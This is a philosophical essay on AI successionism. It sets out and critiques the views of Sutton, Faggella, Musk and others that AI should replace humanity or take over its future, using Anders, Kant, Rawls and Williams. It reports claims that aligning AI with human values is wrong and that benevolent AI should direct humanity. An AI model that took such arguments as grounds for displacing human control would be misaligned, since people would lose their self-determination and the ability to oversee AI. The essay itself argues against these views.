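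He told Jacobin for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that our consciousness "can go on without meat humans". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio replied in the same article that people like Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime.

Patel's own objection was milder. He said that the Nazis were human too and that we would worry about handing power to a generation of them, so calling AIs part of humanity does little to settle whether we should hand power to them. He would rather give AIs good values first, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give them.

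### A "worthy successor"

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more particular than Sutton about who should take over. He wants a "worthy successor", one that is conscious and keeps developing new powers. Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium Faggella held on the subject in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, set a similar condition on Faggella's podcast, in The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

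Samuel says that successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. She does not consider the view fringe, and she met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium. Their attendance does not prove that they agree, but when the former congressman Brad Carson said there that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed.

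Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks successionism is unusual even in San Francisco, though she has overheard people say that humanity could disappear if something better replaced it. She finds "handover" much more common, whose supporters want people to survive but would let a benevolent AI direct their future. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends a version of handover, provided the AIs are well tested and willing to revise their moral views. In November 2026 Dario Amodei publicly denied wanting anything of the kind. He wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

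Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a larger group of people who reject AI successors but want transformed versions of themselves to replace the species. For everyone who declined the transformation, the result could be much the same as being replaced by AI.

### The argument, and whose side it takes

The successionist argument can be stated with two premises and a conclusion:

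1. Machines will surpass human beings in what matters.
2. Whoever surpasses others in what matters has the better claim to the future.
3. So it is acceptable for machines to replace human beings.

Sutton puts more weight on the claim that machines will inevitably succeed us, and Moravec on the claim that they will be our children. But the inevitability of death does not make people welcome it, and parents do not usually disappear for their children's benefit. Both men need something like the premises above to persuade us to welcome being replaced.

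Anders would have said that researchers who welcome machine successors had gone over to the side of the machines. T., the exhibition visitor, supposedly ranked the machines above himself because engineers had calculated them down to the last detail, while he had merely been born. Sutton draws almost the same comparison when he says that parents produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, whereas we will understand the minds we design. This overrates the machines. Engineers mostly cannot interpret the AI they train today, so in this respect it is more like a child than an aircraft.

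Elon Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. In 2014 he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us. Musk may have meant less than that, but he does judge humanity by how well it starts something else.

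Teslo also met someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He sounded as if other people had already settled what humans would be for, though he would have preferred a different outcome. Anders described such a man, the human engineer, in 1956. When asked what is to become of him as a human being, the engineer answers "his business" and points his thumb vaguely over his shoulder, with no idea whose business it is or whether any department deals with it.

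Sutton and Moravec don't seem ashamed, though. They sound like proud parents, which is closer to the Promethean pride that Anders thought had turned into shame. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* also suggests that people are drawn to ideas that make replacement look desirable, heroic or inevitable because the dangers of AI are painful to think about. Anders's comparison with threatened people under dictatorships would fit this explanation. But a comforting belief can still be true, so the premises still need testing.

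### Obsolete for what?

A typewriter is obsolete because people want to write and now have a better way to do it, but a pebble cannot be obsolete because nobody made it for anything. An essay on Political Theology Network points out that we call things obsolete when they no longer serve human ends, so the phrase "obsolescence of the human" applies the word to the beings whose ends define it. This may be what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, which is putting something in the wrong class. His example was a visitor who has seen all the colleges in Oxford and asks where the university is.

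The objection is right about human beings as such, but a person can be obsolete *as* something. Maria became obsolete as a telephone agent because the company wanted its calls answered and found a cheaper way to do it. The mistake is to call a person obsolete without saying as what, since that would require knowing what people are for.

Anders thought human beings were not for anything. In one of his Molussian myths, the gods finish the world and soon grow bored with creatures that all follow their purposes, so they add one more, which they knead but do not bake. The essay takes this to mean that humans were obsolete from the beginning. To me, the myth seems to support the objection instead, because a being that never had a purpose cannot lose it.

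Anders could reply that people now judge humans by the standard for machines. He writes that a device exists to perform one special task, which is the whole justification for its existence. The human engineer applies this rule to himself. Critics had complained for a hundred years that working conditions "used" the worker, but he complains that there are limits to how far he can be used. Once people think this way, "obsolete human" starts to make sense to them, and an army or an employer may act on the idea.

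His reply explains how people came to use the phrase, but does not make the judgment correct. People set the standard, as the air force did for the pilots. A future AI might have goals of its own, and a woman could literally be obsolete relative to those goals. That could put her in danger, but it would not make her worthless, just as a householder is not worthless because a burglar has no use for him.

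The first premise has the same gap, because it leaves open to whom "what matters" matters. OpenAI's charter defines human-level AI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet that definition by surpassing people only in what employers pay for. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human, which is a fair criticism of such definitions.

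It is less effective against Bentham's Bulldog, who expects AIs to surpass people in virtue as well, because their builders can aim directly at compassion and honesty, whereas evolution did not. But many of the things people care about are ties to particular people. Even if a neighbour is a kinder father than mine, he has no claim to take my father's place.

### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) distinguishes things that have a price, which an equivalent can replace, from things that have dignity, which have no equivalent. Skill and diligence at work have a market price, Kant wrote, while keeping promises and being kind on principle have an inner worth. An AI that answers customers better than Maria therefore lowers the price of her skill without affecting her dignity. The dying patient who regretted that the doctors had no "spare men" was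 complaining of having no equivalent, which is what Kant meant by dignity.

Kant based dignity on autonomy, the ability to follow a moral law that one's own reason prescribes, and he ascribed it to every rational being. A machine with this ability would therefore have dignity too. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) similarly hold that humans have absolute value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They suggest that a successor that could preserve this value might be useful if a catastrophe threatened to wipe people out.

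Even if such abilities give people their worth, machines with more of them would not be worth more, because dignity does not come in degrees. The philosopher John Rawls compared moral personality to being inside a circle, where some points are closer to the centre but all are equally inside. A machine that was a moral genius would have the same protection as everyone else against being traded for another being. This defeats the successionists' second premise. Lavazza and Vilaça's successor does not conflict with this view of dignity, because it takes over only when people are already dying out.

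Kant's account has difficulty including newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, because they cannot follow a moral law. Kantians often answer that these people belong to a kind of being that normally can. That answer again relies on species membership, which successionists regard as irrelevant. If worth depended on the capacity to feel, babies would have it, but so would many animals and possibly some machines.

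### Morals as cut flowers

Anders believed in human dignity too, but he could not use Kant's argument for it. In section 7 of his essay on shame, he defends Kant for separating what is from what ought to be. Kant also saw a chance to find freedom in the fact that people do not wholly belong to nature, but Anders thinks we have lost that chance.

Anders also gives up the defence of humanity that readers would expect from him. He writes that no position is further from his own than the belief that things are good because they are as they are. Species change, and even if the human species had never changed, this would not oblige anyone to preserve it. In his view, science has shown us a universe that is neither good nor evil. Our morals have no roots in it and concern nobody but ourselves, and he adds that a moralist's life today is not a happy one.

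This deprives Anders of an easy argument against successionists, but it weakens their own argument more. If human beings are not good merely because evolution produced them, then AI is not good merely because it comes next. Sutton's four steps show at most who will have power. A morally indifferent universe also has no point of view for anyone to take. Sutton's phrase about the universe's point of view goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who meant that no individual's good counts for more than another's, which gives machines no advantage over people.

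Anders objects that people give up being the measure of things for the sake of their devices. He compares this to suicide, which he says religions forbid because the person belittles himself in a way that only the highest authority may. He considers this a presumptuous kind of humility. People who turn themselves into things are, in his view, even more presumptuous, because they invent a harm that no god would have sent them. Anders imagines a theologian of the year 2000 reporting that man made himself a master only to become a servant in a new way.

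The comparison fits successionists better than it fits pilots in a centrifuge. Anyone who gives up humanity's claim to the future gives up other people's claims as well as their own, however modest that sounds. Sutton partly accepts this, because he told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That condition conflicts with the rest of his argument. He says people do not agree on how to run the world, and succession is hardly voluntary if it will happen whatever they want.

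A reviewer in Public Discourse thinks *The Obsolescence of the Human* needs a firmer foundation. He or she finds Anders's appeals to feeling too vague and thinks we need a Christian account of human nature and its purpose to judge which technologies go against it. Such an account would support Anders's critique only for readers who share the faith. It might not help against successionists either, since something else could in principle fulfill our purpose better than we do.

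Whether Anders's argument justifies preferring humans depends on what he means by "measure". The word could mean that people do the judging or that only what is good for people counts, and his objection requires only the first. Someone who judges by her own standards can still conclude that an ape's pain matters as much as a child's, and Anders laughed at philosophers who set one species against all the others. So he is not biased toward his own species. But for the same reason, if a woman thinks hard and decides by her own standards that machines deserve the future more than we do, he can object only that she may not decide it for the rest of us.

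### Loyalty to one's own species

In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The psychologist Richard Ryder had coined the word around 1970 to compare favouring one's own species with favouring one's own race, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous.

*Why I am not a successionist* partly accepts the charge. It agrees that a theory of value could hardly require biological humans, but still favours humanity, as a person favours family over strangers with similar traits. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this attitude. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. If a human being wanted to help them, Williams thought, the only question left would be which side that person was on. Singer replied that people have asked the same question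 in defence of their race or nation.

Singer is right that loyalty has limits. A father may feed his own child before a stranger's, but he may not steal the stranger's food. Similarly, loyalty would not justify people in tormenting a conscious machine, though it might justify them in keeping their place. They may not need loyalty to defend keeping it. A surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others, even though five lives count for more than one. The patient is not prejudiced if he refuses, and a conscious machine could refuse on the same ground.

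Successionists such as Sutton and Moravec also appeal to family feeling when they ask us to care about AIs because they are our offspring. But parents do not love their children for being superior, and if it matters that someone is ours, human children have at least as good a claim to our care. If only merit matters, we should be just as happy to be replaced by machines that someone else built.

### If machines could be happy

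The strongest reply successionists have is that machine minds might be conscious and live far better lives than ours. They could also be far more numerous. Bentham's Bulldog imagines using the resources of space to create as many happy digital minds as possible. If these minds had political rights, they would eventually make nearly all decisions simply by outnumbering us, and Bentham's Bulldog considers this to be in the liberal tradition. Sutton has likewise said that we should regard some AIs more as citizens than as tools and that it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

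Nobody can rule out that an AI will someday have subjective experience. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers, and the median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance that such an AI would exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100.

The most urgent response is that we could be wrong about whether a particular machine is conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a future full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he called a Disneyland without children. A chatbot trained on human writing will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any. Competition would not select for happiness, because the AI that takes over will be the one best at gaining power. People could wait a thousand years to be sure and still build a successor, but they could not come back after making way for a machine that feels nothing. Faggella and Rees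 should accept this response, since both insist that a successor be conscious.

Even if the machines were happy, we could add them to the world without removing anyone. They could use energy that never reaches the Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider giving people one ten-thousandth of all resources and digital minds the rest. Someone who cares only about total happiness would find this 99.99 per cent as good as giving the machines everything, and people could still become much richer than they are today. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a similar deal, in which human values govern the nearby part of space. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession*, who has some sympathy for successionism, draws a comparison with forests, saying they would be delighted if an improved forest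 existed somewhere but would not replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety has value too.

So happy machines give people a reason to share, and only someone who insisted on having the last ten-thousandth would need to get rid of the people. The weak point is enforcement, because once people had lost their influence, they would depend on the machines to keep the agreement.

Philosophers also disagree about whether we owe anything to minds that do not exist yet. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If he is right, nobody is worse off when we decline to create a trillion happy machines. Those who think we should maximise total happiness regard declining to create them as a terrible waste.

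Successionism is hardest to answer in the version where nobody dies early. People might voluntarily have fewer and fewer children and leave the world to machines they had come to trust. The case of the surgeon's patient doesn't answer this version, because nobody is sacrificed. But people alive today could still lose something. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile. He thinks that much of what people do, from cancer research to writing novels, would then seem pointless to them, even though they would live as long as before. A successor could prevent some of this loss if it cared about what people had begun and wanted to read their novels. People would first have to live alongside it for a long time to find out whether it did.
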